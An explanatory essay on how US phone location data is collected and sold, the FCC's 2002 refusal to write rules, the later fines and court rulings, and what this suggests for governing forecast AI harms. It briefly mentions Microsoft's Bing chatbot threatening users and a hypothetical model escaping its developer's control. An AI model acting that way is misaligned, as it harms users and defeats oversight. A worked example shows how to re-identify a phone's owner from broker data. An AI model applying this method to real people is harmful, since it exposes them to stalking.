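# What the spread of location surveillance teaches about governing forecast AI harms

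## How a phone's location becomes something that can be bought

Location data record where a device, and so usually its owner, was at a given time. Mobile phones produce them all day as a by-product of making calls and running apps, and a large trade in them has developed in the United States. Its customers include advertisers, retailers, hedge funds, bail agents and government agencies.

Around 2000, before phone location data was traded on any scale, regulators, the phone industry and privacy groups expected mobile phones to let companies and governments track people. Yet there were few binding American rules until the trade was well established. The reasons for this delay matter beyond phones because governments must now decide how much to do about forecasts of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before the harm appears. Explaining the delay requires knowing who held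 the location records, who paid whom for them, and where along the way a rule could have applied. The records reach buyers through two supply chains, one starting with the phone company and the other with apps.

### From the carrier

A phone company, or carrier, has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call to it. Each tower divides its surroundings into sectors, and the carrier logs which tower and sector a phone used, and when. This log is called cell-site location information. A customer cannot turn this logging off and still have a working phone.

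Carriers also sold access to their customers' whereabouts. *In the Matter of AT&T, Inc* (2024), an order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, gives the clearest account of that business. Until March 2019, AT&T charged two wholesalers, LocationSmart and Zumigo, for answering queries about where its customers were. These wholesalers, known as aggregators, resold the access to companies whose services depended on location, or to middlemen who resold it again. In all, 88 companies got access, including the two aggregators.

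Motherboard's *I Gave a Bounty Hunter $300. Then He Located Our Phone* (2019) traced how one phone's location changed hands. T-Mobile supplied it to Zumigo, which supplied it to a company called Microbilt, which supplied it to a bounty hunter (someone who tracks down people who skip bail). The bounty hunter gave it to a contact in the bail industry, who gave it to the reporter. Six parties could have seen where the phone was. Microbilt's price list, which Boing Boing reproduced from the article, started at $4.95 to find a phone once and about $12.95 for live updates. If the bounty hunter paid close to those prices, nearly all of the $300 was mark-up.

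On its face, an FCC rule forbade much of what AT&T was doing. Since 2007, the rule has required carriers to notify customers and get their express agreement, known as opt-in consent, before most disclosures of their data. AT&T's contracts made the last company in the chain responsible for getting that consent. AT&T checked each day that every request came with a consent record, but it did not verify the consent before giving access to the data.

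The case of Securus, a prison phone company, exposed the weakness. Securus had approval to use phone locations to handle inmates' collect calls, but it also ran a service that located phones for police and prison officials, which AT&T had never reviewed. AT&T conceded to the FCC that it could not tell the two kinds of request apart because the consent records looked identical.

### From the app

The second chain bypasses the carrier. A smartphone calculates its position mainly from GPS signals, but also from nearby Wi-Fi networks, and any app with the user's permission can read the result. Developers usually build apps partly from software development kits, which are blocks of ready-made code that other companies supply for advertising, maps or usage statistics. A kit can generally use any permission its host app has. When a user lets a weather app see her location, the maker of a kit in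 that app may receive it too, and may pay the developer for it.

Each location reading usually comes with an advertising identifier, a resettable number on the phone that lets apps and advertisers recognise the device. The trade depends on this identifier because it lets a company link a morning reading from a weather app to an evening reading from a game on the same phone.

Location also leaves the phone through advertising auctions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, described the process in *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, its complaint against a data broker, a company that buys or collects personal data and sells it. According to the complaint, an app with advertising space to fill sends an exchange a "bid request" containing the advertising identifier, the time, the app's name, the make of phone and, if location sharing is on, precise coordinates.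 Would-be advertisers see the request and bid, all within a fraction of a second. The winner pays to show its advertisement, but the losing bidders have seen the same data without paying for the space.

The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla broke the ad exchanges' terms by keeping the contents of bid requests even when it lost the auction. The company estimated that about 60% of its consumer data came from auctions between January 2018 and June 2020. In 2019, it gathered over 273 million advertising identifiers with locations attached. The exchanges' terms were almost the only barrier to keeping the data. In a commentary on the case, the FTC repeated experts' warning that few technical controls, if any, stop a bidder from keeping what it sees.

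Location data often passes through several brokers between these sources and the final customer. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc. and Venntel, Inc.*, Gravy Analytics, a Virginia firm, bought from suppliers that had sometimes bought from other suppliers, and it advertised more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. It sold the data in several forms. A customer could buy batches of raw data that gave the coordinates, time and identifier for each point. It could draw a boundary around a building (a geofence), pick a period, and get a list of the devices inside. Or it could skip the coordinates and rent one of over 1,100 ready-made audiences, such as "Early Risers" or "Likely Republican Voter". Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold to public-sector customers, and its tools could follow a single device continuously.

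The app asks the phone's owner for consent, and the broker, which never deals with the owner, relies on the app to have obtained it. One of Gravy's suppliers showed users a screen that began "Let's get you some cash" and asked for their location to find nearby offers. The screen did not mention brokers or government buyers. When a supplier drew on thousands of apps, Mobilewalla typically checked the disclosures of three to five of them, and only once. Both companies settled with the FTC, so no court tested these allegations, though many rest on the companies' own emails and sales documents.

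### The trade in 2026

Dollar estimates of the trade are poor. MarketsandMarkets' *Location Analytics Market* values the "location analytics" market at $13.88 billion for 2026, but that figure covers much more than the sale of phone records, including data from connected equipment and its analysis. Counts of firms are a little better. California requires data brokers to register every year, and Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026) counted over 500 on the March list, of which about 110 reported gathering precise geolocation. General Motors, LexisNexis and T-Mobile are on the register.

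Brokers fill in the register themselves, and some make mistakes. EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) listed 33 firms that had reported dealings with buyers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Seven of them then told the privacy group that their entries were wrong, and one of the seven added that it did not collect precise geolocation after all. Other firms are missing from the register. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* compared the state registers and found many brokers that had registered in one state but not in others. The figure of 110 is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

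Gravy Analytics, one of the older location sellers, now belongs to Unacast, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Gravy Analytics illegally tracked locations of a billion devices, FTC says*. Besides Gravy, the FTC has pursued the location sellers InMarket, X-Mode and Kochava, according to AdExchanger's *Reflecting on the FTC's Latest Settlements With Sellers of Sensitive Location Data*. Neudata's *Everything you need to know about location data in 2026* (2026) lists more than 400 location datasets for investors, who use footfall in shops to estimate a company's sales. The two leading vendors together have over 150 investment clients.

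Penlink is a prominent seller to governments. Its Webloc system uses data from apps and advertising to monitor hundreds of millions of people, according to Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026). Paganini (2026) reported in *Citizen Lab* that Webloc's users include US immigration enforcement, the military and several police departments.

### How precise the records are

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about a robbery at a Virginia credit union, the Supreme Court compared carriers' records with a third kind, Google's Location History. Google kept that history for users who switched it on, and the police obtained it with a warrant. It therefore belongs to neither supply chain, but it is still the best measure of what a phone can record.

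| Source | How finely it places a phone | Readings per phone per day |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier's tower records | a sector of 1/8 to 4 square miles | 101 |
| Google Location History | within about 20 metres | 720 |
| Gravy Analytics | coordinates to five decimal places, about 1 metre | about 17 |
| Mobilewalla | a radius as small as 25 metres | about 23 |

The first two rows are the Court's figures. The brokers' rows are based on their own sales claims, as quoted by the FTC. Their daily readings are calculated by dividing advertised signals by advertised devices.

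Google's 720 readings a day amount to one every two minutes, compared with about one every 15 minutes for the carrier. The difference in area is much larger. A circle with a 20-metre radius covers about 1,250 square metres, and the tower sectors in the comparison range from about 260 to more than 8,000 times that size. Location History can therefore identify the building a phone is in and estimate the floor, whereas a tower sector narrows its location only to a neighbourhood.

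Gravy's one-metre figure reflects the five decimal places in its coordinates, not their accuracy. A phone's GPS reading is commonly several metres out, and worse indoors, which casts doubt on the FTC's conclusion that the data could reveal which room a person was in. The brokers' traces are also thin, averaging around twenty readings a day, and the number probably varies widely between phones with many apps that read location and phones with hardly any. The length of the histories makes up for this, since Gravy offered at least three years and Mobilewalla advertised more than five.

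### Why removing the names does not hide the person

The brokers' raw files typically label each location point with an identifier instead of a name, and companies in the trade have often called such data anonymous. But few people share the same set of places, so those places can reveal who someone is.

de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, measured how few. They took fifteen months of carrier records for one and a half million people, with locations by the hour and no finer than the carrier's antennas allowed. They then asked how many points, each a place and a time, it took before only one person's trace would fit. Four points were enough for 95% of people. Blurring the data did little good. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so making records ten times coarser would cut it by only about a fifth.

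People are only slightly harder to single out by their location data in a larger population. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* extrapolated from samples of up to a million people to a population of 20 million, and estimated that four location points would still single out at least 73% of people and five would single out at least 90%.

To put a name to a unique record in a dataset, however, somebody has to know the four points from another source. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, had looked at home and workplace, two places that are easy to know about a person. They used synthetic records that the Census Bureau had modelled on real ones, covering about 103 million workers in 42 states, and counted how many people share each pair of locations. They called the people who share a pair an anonymity set. The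 larger the set, the better a person can hide in it.

When home and work were each known to the census block, often a single city block, the median worker was the only person with that pair of locations. When each was known to the census tract, an area about the size of a ZIP code, the median worker was in a group of 21 with the same pair, and 5% of workers were still unique. The median group was large, at 34,980 people, only when the locations were known no more precisely than the county.

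Golle and Partridge made the worst-case assumption that if a unique match exists, someone will find it. They also cited an experiment by the researcher John Krumm in which identifying people proved harder in practice. Krumm used two weeks of GPS data from the cars of 172 volunteers to locate their homes with a median error under 60 metres. But when he looked the homes up in an online phone directory, he named only a little over 5% of the drivers.

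An invented example shows how a determined buyer could identify a phone's owner. The buyer has one week of points for a single advertising identifier, 119 of them at Gravy's average rate. Thirty were recorded between ten at night and six in the morning, and 26 of those are within 25 metres of each other on a residential street, so the owner probably lives there. Another 28, recorded on weekdays between nine and five, are at a hospital across town, which is probably where the owner works. A map of land parcels shows that the night-time cluster is on one house, and the county's property records list its owners, a married couple. The hospital's website lists one of them as a nurse. The phone is almost certainly hers, and the buyer can now link her name to the other 65 points, which include an hour at a clinic on Tuesday and a visit to a church on Sunday.

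The method can fail. A night-shift worker's phone is at work overnight and at home during the day, and someone who works from home has only one cluster. A tower block yields hundreds of possible residents, though the workplace will usually narrow the list. Resetting the advertising identifier offers little protection, since the new one soon appears at the same home and workplace.

Buyers can also pay others to do most of the work of identifying a phone's user. Venntel told potential customers that it had tracked one device for 90 days and found its user's "bed down location" and workplace. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla bought phone numbers already matched to advertising identifiers. Other brokers sell the matching names and addresses, whereas Krumm had only a phone directory to make that link.

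### The legal terms

American law on location records depends heavily on who wants them. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment restrains the government, which generally needs a warrant to conduct a search, meaning an intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy. A judge or magistrate issues a warrant when the police show good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *Chatrie*, the police used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the devices that were in a given area at a given time.

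Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to someone else, such as the numbers they dial or the cheques they pass through a bank. For decades this left many company records unprotected. Applied to phone location data, the doctrine would let the police obtain records of a person's movements without a warrant because a carrier or an app already had them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to Location History. But an agency that buys data from a broker, as Venntel's customers did, doesn't demand it from anyone. Critics call this the data broker loophole because the government buys data that it would need a warrant to demand.

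The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies, and only statutes and regulations limit what they collect and sell. The FCC's opt-in rule applies to carriers but not to app developers or brokers, whom the FTC has had to pursue under its general consumer-protection statute.

Regulatory lag is the time between a capability coming into use and a binding rule that limits it. This lag is hard to measure for American phones because carriers had an opt-in rule from 2007, but AT&T was still selling customers' locations without verifying their consent in 2019.

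## The 2002 refusal to write location privacy rules, and what followed

The carriers' duty to ask before disclosing a customer's location predates the 2007 rule. Congress created it in 1999 in a law about emergency calls, the Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act. Turner, Baxenberg and colleagues (2024) described the problem behind the law in *Brief of CTIA*, a court filing for the wireless industry's trade association. A landline has a fixed address, but 911 call centres could not tell where a mobile caller was. The Act let carriers pass a caller's location to the emergency services and, because carriers would now be locating people, added privacy protection.

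Congress added "location" to the statute's definition of "customer proprietary network information", the customer records that carriers must keep confidential. It also said that customers had approved the use or disclosure of "call location information" only if they had given "express prior authorization". For the other records, a carrier could treat a customer's failure to object as approval. Congress defined neither "location" nor "call location information", and 25 years later the carriers and the FCC were in court over how the two terms differed.

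### An industry asks for rules

In November 2000 the trade association, CTIA, asked the FCC to write rules under the new law. It wanted customers to know before their location data were collected, to have a real chance to consent, and to be sure the data were secure. Its motive was partly commercial, since it expected location services to succeed only if customers had given informed consent. FCC commissioner Michael Copps (2002), in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, called it rare for part of the telecommunications industry to ask for rules on itself.

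EPIC supported the request but wanted mandatory rules. CTIA had proposed "safe harbour" rules, which protect a company that follows them without obliging anyone to do so. In *Reply Comments of Electronic Privacy Information Center*, Leanza, Schwartzman and colleagues (2001) suggested what mandatory rules should require. A customer's consent should be specific to the company receiving the data and to the purpose. Carriers should keep a record of each consent for as long as it was valid. They should also get consent before collecting any location data they meant to store, because the police could later obtain stored records with a warrant or subpoena.

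The industry was divided. Cingular, a carrier, and Ericsson, an equipment maker, backed a rulemaking. Verizon Wireless, Sprint PCS and two trade groups argued that it could hold back new services. Sprint PCS also objected that the rules might not reach companies other than carriers, which would confuse customers. EPIC proposed extending the rules to those companies through the FCC's secondary powers, joint action with the FTC or new legislation. The gap Sprint identified was real, since apps later grew into the second supply chain, outside the FCC's opt-in rule.

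Opponents also pointed to *U.S. West v. FCC* (1999), in which a federal appeals court found the FCC's rules on other customer records deficient because the agency had given too little evidence that the harm to privacy was real, or of how it would come about. That test is hard to meet for a regulator who wants to act early, because the best evidence of a harm usually comes after it has occurred. EPIC replied that the court had faulted one poorly supported decision and that a well-supported one would survive.

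### The refusal and the dissent

The FCC turned down CTIA's request for location privacy rules on 24 July 2002. According to RCR Wireless News' *FCC turns down CTIA's location privacy request*, the Republican majority reasoned that the statute already imposed clear duties on carriers and that the market for location services was still developing. It therefore thought it better to "vigorously enforce the law as written". In its order, the majority added that it did not wish "inadvertently to constrain technology or consumer choices".

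These reasons support each other. If the duty is clear, a rule adds little, and what it does add may prove wrong for services that barely exist yet. The European Union, by contrast, adopted binding rules on location data in the same year.

Copps agreed with the majority that the law required opt-in consent, but he denied that this settled how the requirement would work in practice. He cited the companies' own filings, in which they disagreed about basic terms.

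| Question left open | Lighter duty on carriers | Heavier duty on carriers |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as location information? | Not the nearest cell tower (Cingular, CTIA) | Any information about where a customer is (EPIC) |
| Can consent be implied? | Yes, when a customer asks for a service that needs it, such as driving directions (Leap Wireless) | Never for stored records that identify a person (Nokia) |
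| Does collection itself need consent? | No (Leap Wireless) | Yes, if the carrier will store the data (EPIC) |

The 2001 filings also contained a dispute that Copps did not list, which turned out to matter at least as much as those he did. Leap Wireless wanted the FCC to accept that carriers could not be responsible for what third parties did with location data, while EPIC wanted to stop carriers from escaping their duties by contracting the work out.

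Copps feared that the FCC would now handle location privacy questions piecemeal, after companies had already violated people's privacy. He also expected the confusion to keep customers away from location services and to make carriers and equipment makers invest too little in them. He was right about the piecemeal response, but location services spread widely without the rules, contrary to his second forecast. Nobody knows how fast the market would have grown with rules, so its growth does not show that the majority was right to worry about constraining it.

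Shortly after the refusal, the FCC said it would take up standards for wireless location data in a separate proceeding. It never opened one, as Turner and colleagues pointed out. The rules it adopted in 2007 covered customer records in general. They required carriers to get opt-in consent and take "reasonable measures" against unauthorised access, but the FCC declined to set minimum safeguards and let carriers choose their own.

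### How the safeguards failed

Sprint and T-Mobile sold location data through the same two aggregators as AT&T. All three relied on contracts to secure consent and did not verify it. The FCC later called this "the honor system", according to *Sprint Corporation v. FCC* (Pan, 2025), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

T-Mobile vetted uses of its data in advance, approving each one as a "campaign" with its own ID number, which the buyer had to include in every request. One buyer, LocateUrCell, was approved to help people find missing phones, but it also used its ID to locate people for companies in the bail business without those people's consent. T-Mobile learned of this from a third party around July 2017, and could not tell the proper requests from the others because they all carried the same ID.

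The FCC also knew by 2017 that outsiders were getting customers' locations through these programmes, according to EPIC's *Multiple Courts Confirm Carriers Must Protect Your Phone Location Data*. But it opened the investigation that led to fines only after press reports in 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) recounts.

The first of those reports, in the *New York Times* in May 2018, was about Securus, the prison phone company. Securus asked police officers to upload a warrant or other legal authority before it located a phone, but it did not check what they uploaded. Cory Hutcheson, a Missouri sheriff, tracked people without a court order by submitting irrelevant documents, including his car insurance policy. He went to prison for six months, according to Wireless Estimator's *Supreme Court rules 8-1*.

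T-Mobile cut Securus off the next day but kept selling location data to others until February 2019. Sprint suspended one of its two aggregators, then relaunched its programme in August 2018 with new audit and reporting requirements. The FCC found little evidence that Sprint had carried them out effectively. When Motherboard's reporter bought a phone's location through a bounty hunter in January 2019, Sprint did not know that Microbilt, which supplied the bounty hunter, had access to Sprint customers' data. Sprint closed its programme that May.

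People outside the two carriers uncovered all three abuses. T-Mobile's risk assessments in 2016 and 2018 apparently missed them, and the FCC found no evidence that Sprint had audited anyone before 2018.

It is hard to say how much of this the 2002 refusal caused. The opt-in rule had been in force for a decade by the time T-Mobile learned about LocateUrCell, so the carriers already had to obtain consent, but there was no reliable check that anyone had obtained it. Rules written in 2002 might or might not have required one. EPIC's proposal for consent records would not have been enough by itself, since AT&T received such a record with every request and still could not recognise the false ones. CTIA's safe harbour could have made matters worse by protecting carriers that relied on contracts. In 2024 Turner and colleagues defended T-Mobile and Sprint partly by arguing that they had followed CTIA's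 guidelines.

The case cannot prove that FCC rules would have prevented the abuse, because the FCC did not write them. It does show that a general duty failed to prevent the abuse when carriers could interpret that duty for themselves and the FCC did not police it.

### The fines and the "fair notice" defence

The FCC proposed fines in February 2020, more than 17 years after the majority had promised vigorous enforcement, and made them final in April 2024. The fines totaled about $196 million, with $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint. T-Mobile had merged with Sprint in 2020 and was liable for both companies' fines.

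The law capped the fine for a single violation at about $2 million, but the FCC counted each company with access to a carrier's data as a separate violation, which made 73 for T-Mobile and 11 for Sprint. It fined the carriers only for days after a 30-day grace period that began with the Securus story, so they paid nothing for the years of unverified sales before it. For each violation, it charged $40,000 for the first day and $2,500 for every day after that. It then raised T-Mobile's total by 75% and doubled Sprint's because it considered their conduct egregious. Before that increase, T-Mobile's fine works out to about $627,000 per company, which corresponds to nearly eight months of continued access.

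Two of the five commissioners dissented. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the FCC, agreed with the carriers that the statute did not cover the data. Nathan Simington objected to counting one failure as many violations. He also warned that the fines would close off one of the few consent-based sources of location data and send its users to unregulated apps. Turner and colleagues built on this warning, arguing that the orders had forced carriers out of the business. The dates do not support that claim for T-Mobile and Sprint, which closed their programmes in 2019, before the FCC proposed the fines. But the orders may well discourage carriers from returning to the business, and they did not address the apps.

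In the D.C. Circuit, T-Mobile and Sprint admitted the facts but disputed the law. One of their defences was fair notice, the constitutional principle that the government may not punish conduct without first making clear that the law forbids it. CTIA, which had asked the FCC in 2000 to clarify the law, filed a brief supporting the carriers and argued that its members had no way of knowing what the law covered.

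The argument depended on how the carriers got the data. A phone registers with nearby towers all day, even when no one is using it. According to Turner and colleagues, the statute protected only the location of a customer's *use* of the phone service, meaning a call, so these automatic registrations fell outside it. The statute also required that the carrier obtain the information "solely" through its relationship with a phone customer. They argued that the registrations failed this test because they also supported internet access, which the law treats as a different kind of service. They cited the FCC's record as well. The agency had declined to write rules in 2002, and the examples of protected location data it gave in 2013 all involved calls. In 2016 it adopted privacy rules for internet providers that mentioned "geo-location", but Congress cancelled them the following year.

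CTIA had wanted clear rules in 2000, but it had also wanted a narrow definition of location information. In its petition that year, it had already suggested that the nearest cell tower did not count, so it had not simply changed sides.

In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit rejected these arguments. Writing for the court, Judge Florence Pan reasoned that customers are using the service even between calls, because their phones connect to towers so that they can make and receive calls at any moment. Congress had used "location" for the general duty and the narrower "call location information" for the emergency exception, and Pan inferred that it meant the two to differ. The court also rejected the carriers' argument about the word "solely," because each customer had a single relationship with the company that covered both calls and data.

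The fair notice defence failed for the same reason. Pan held that when an agency enforces the most natural reading of a statute, the statute itself generally gives enough warning. The 2013 examples did not contradict that reading, because the FCC had declined then to give a complete list.

This ruling favours the 2002 majority's legal position more than Copps's because, in one appeals court's view, the statute was clear enough for the FCC to enforce without further rules. But its timing supports Copps's warning that people would not know what "location information" meant until a court decided the question after a violation. Rules might have settled the meaning sooner, though carriers could also have challenged that definition in court.

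### Fines that carriers need not pay

The dispute that reached the Supreme Court was about whether the FCC's process for fining the carriers violated their right to a jury trial. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Court had ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings. The carriers argued that the FCC had penalized them in the same way. The Fifth Circuit agreed and cancelled AT&T's fine, while the Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other carriers' fines.

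The answer depends on how an FCC fine works. The agency notifies a company of the alleged violation, considers its response and issues an order stating the penalty. The company can then pay and appeal to a court, which has no jury and defers to the FCC on the facts. If it doesn't pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue for the money, and the company can have a jury decide that case from scratch. All four carriers had paid and appealed.

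The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this process by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*. As the Congressional Research Service explains, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a jury trial need not come before the FCC's order, provided it comes before anyone's obligations are final. An FCC order does not make them final. The agency cannot seize the money, charge interest or hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. Its findings carry no weight at the trial, where it is "as if the Commission never found any facts at all" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders*, 2026).

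The FCC kept its power to issue fines because the fines are not binding. If its orders had been enforceable immediately, like those in *Jarkesy*, issuing them without a jury would probably have been unconstitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas accepted the majority's view of the Seventh Amendment but dissented over the outcome for the carriers. He wrote that they had paid in good faith because the FCC had ordered that payment "shall be made" within 30 days.

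Commentators disagree about how much enforcement power is left. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, predicted that carriers would decline to pay and wait for a lawsuit, and said the FCC lacked the resources to bring all the cases. The agency's record on illegal robocalls partly supports this. According to Turner and colleagues, the FCC had referred nine unpaid robocall fines since 2017 to the Justice Department, which had sued over one and apparently let five others expire. Telecom lawyers quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon, T-Mobile Want Refunds on Location Data Fines* (2026) were less sure that refusals would become common. They thought the department would probably back the FCC over large fines, and that a carrier has good reason not to defy the agency that regulates it. A large carrier is also easier to find and collect from than many robocallers, so the robocall figures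 may overstate how weak enforcement against carriers would be. Still, the Justice Department now decides whether to pursue a carrier that refuses to pay.

The Court took no position on whether the carriers should get their money back, and the litigation continues.

| Carrier | Fine | Appeals court | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $57 million | Fifth Circuit cancelled it | Supreme Court reversed that ruling and returned the case to the Fifth Circuit |
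| Verizon | $47 million | Second Circuit upheld it | Supreme Court affirmed, and refused a rehearing in August |
| T-Mobile and Sprint | $92 million | D.C. Circuit upheld it | Petition before the Supreme Court |

Verizon had sought the rehearing to preserve its refund claim, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-567*, the docket for its case, records the refusal. T-Mobile's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed in June 2026 by Walker, Balikian and colleagues (2026), asked the justices to reconsider the company's payment and to decide whether "location" in the 1999 statute means only the location of calls. The justices were due to consider the petition on 4 December, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-1422* (2026). If they take up the question about location and side with T-Mobile, most of the location data that carriers collect could fall outside the statute on which the FCC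 based its fines.

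## The view that rules must come before the market forms

One explanation for the long delay in limiting the American location trade is that lawmakers missed the period when a rule would have caused little disruption. On this view, people can often see roughly what a harm will be before a market forms. Once it forms, investments and habits build up around it and make any rule more disruptive. Meanwhile, the public grows used to what it first objected to, and demand for a rule fades. A rough rule made before the harm is common therefore does more good than a refined one made late. Any of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

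### Seeing the harm in outline

Much of people's privacy has depended on the cost of surveillance rather than on law. Following a stranger all day used to take several people and a car, so it was rare, and legislators had little reason to restrict it. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) takes this point from the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argues that when technology removes such a barrier, people lose something comparable to a legal right, and that lawmakers tend to overlook the loss because nobody wrote the protection down. By 2019, finding a phone cost about $5. Anyone who notices that such a cost is about to fall can foresee the loss without predicting a business model.

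*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, supports this premise for harms that occur through known mechanisms. New technologies often cause harm this way. For example, regulators can predict much of what a new engine's exhaust will do because they know what the pollutants do. The slowest and most bitter disputes were about newly discovered mechanisms, such as how chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer.

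The harms of location tracking could be foreseen because they arose in a familiar way. In 2001, before app stores and real-time advertising auctions existed, EPIC could already argue that the police would obtain stored locations by subpoena. Some AI harms, such as cheaper fraud or surveillance, are similarly familiar. A model that escapes its developer's control would cause harm in a new way, so the premise that harms can be foreseen before a market forms is weaker in that case.

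### The Collingridge dilemma

The second premise, that rules become harder to impose once a market forms, comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of the problem in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young and society can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

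People who favour early rules usually cite the second half, but the first half counts against them. If it is right, early regulators lack good grounds for acting at all, which is a bigger problem than not knowing how to word a rule. In 2002 the FCC majority relied on the first half when it pointed to a still-developing market, and Copps's dissent relied on the second.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies and questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. In the case of location surveillance, the assumption about knowledge was doubtful from the start, because the industry's trade association had asked for privacy rules in 2000.

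As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge wanted governments to favour decisions they could correct later, rather than simply regulate early. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". To keep it low, he preferred small steps, several competing options, low fixed investment, and continued monitoring to find mistakes quickly.

By that standard, some early rules are much better than others. EPIC wanted carriers to get consent before collecting any location data they meant to store. If that rule had proved too strict, the FCC could have relaxed it and the carriers could have started storing data the next day. The damage from a rule that is too lax is much harder to undo, because a broker that has sold copies of five years of location histories cannot get them all back.

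The premise that markets become entrenched does not fit the carriers very well. AT&T, T-Mobile and Sprint had all stopped selling location data through the aggregators within about a year of the first press report in 2018. The business was a sideline for them, and the main obstacle to ending it was that few outsiders knew about it. The premise fits the app trade better, since many brokers have no other business and many free apps depend on advertising. Entrenchment seems to depend less on a market's age than on how many firms would lose their main income if it closed.

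Lead in petrol is a more extreme case. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, recounts that many experts warned about its health effects in 1925, but the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Late control sometimes works, however. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, and regulation has since roughly kept pace with the growth of pollution. The article counts this as a success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

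### Getting used to it

In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, makes the fullest case for the premise about habit. He argues that unless lawmakers intervene, companies will extract all the data, labour and attention they can to develop AI, and people will get used to it. The lie in his title is the claim that companies will do this for the public's benefit.

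He argues that companies have long collected data without a purpose, expecting it to prove valuable, and that AI now gives them a use for it. He also does not expect voluntary restraint to last. Google held back from offering face recognition because of its dangers, but two smaller firms, Clearview AI and PimEyes, then offered it. Mobilewalla allegedly kept data from auctions it had lost, which fits his account of extraction.

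Hartzog calls the second process the "technology normalization cycle". A company announces a tool that many people find creepy. Critics object, the company reassures them, and people are uneasy when they first encounter the tool. The company keeps using it until it seems ordinary, perhaps after lawmakers have added a procedural step such as an impact assessment. Then another company announces something more invasive.

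Hartzog and colleagues explain why the law does not interrupt this cycle. They define a "privacy nick" as a use of technology that makes more of people's information known or used but carries little risk of immediate harm. One grocery shop that recognises its customers' faces is an example. It would be oppressive if every building did this, but no single shop brings that about. Privacy law mostly reacts to "chops", their term for large and immediate harms such as stalking. Legal protection also often depends on what privacy people reasonably expect, and each nick lowers that expectation a little, so the next intrusion is less likely to violate it.

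Courts can add to the problem by waiting for public attitudes toward a new form of surveillance to settle before ruling on it. According to *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, judges who wait give up some of their power to shape those attitudes.

One objection is that people may stop complaining because they were wrong to worry. Hartzog concedes that many people came to love caller ID, Facebook's News Feed and turn-by-turn directions, all of which once seemed creepy. He replies that people can also get used to harmful things, and that habit changes their views without their thinking it through. That is a good reason not to treat silence as consent, but it gives regulators no way to know in advance which worries will prove mistaken.

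The psychological evidence for habituation is indirect. Hartzog and colleagues cite research showing that repeated exposure to something made people like it more, and experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe suggesting that people see a behaviour as more normal when it becomes more common. They admit that nobody has established whether routine surveillance makes people approve of surveillance. Finding out would mean following people for years. They argue that the law should not wait that long, because normalisation might have gone too far by then. The need for long studies explains why good evidence would come late, but it does not show that habituation happens.

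The history of phone tracking gives the premise mixed support. After well over a decade of smartphones, the Supreme Court still found in 2026 that people had privacy rights in their location history, which is hard to reconcile with Hartzog and colleagues' claim that society is "on track to tolerate everything". But their distinction between nicks and chops matches the public reaction. The outcry of 2018 and 2019 was about a sheriff and bounty hunters tracking particular people, and it ended the carriers' sales of location data. Apps routinely collected locations too, but this caused less alarm and continued.

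### The argument from missing evidence

A similar dispute about timing arose over AI in 2024. The California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

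*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two of the bill's opponents. Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed, such as mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on the risks of how people used them. California adopted a narrower bill the following year.

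Casper and colleagues, who are AI researchers, reply that demanding evidence first can delay rules. Some harms are slow and difficult to measure. For example, a language model trained not to insult a group of people may still describe them in subtly biased ways. Companies also hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. And a good record can mislead when a harm has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

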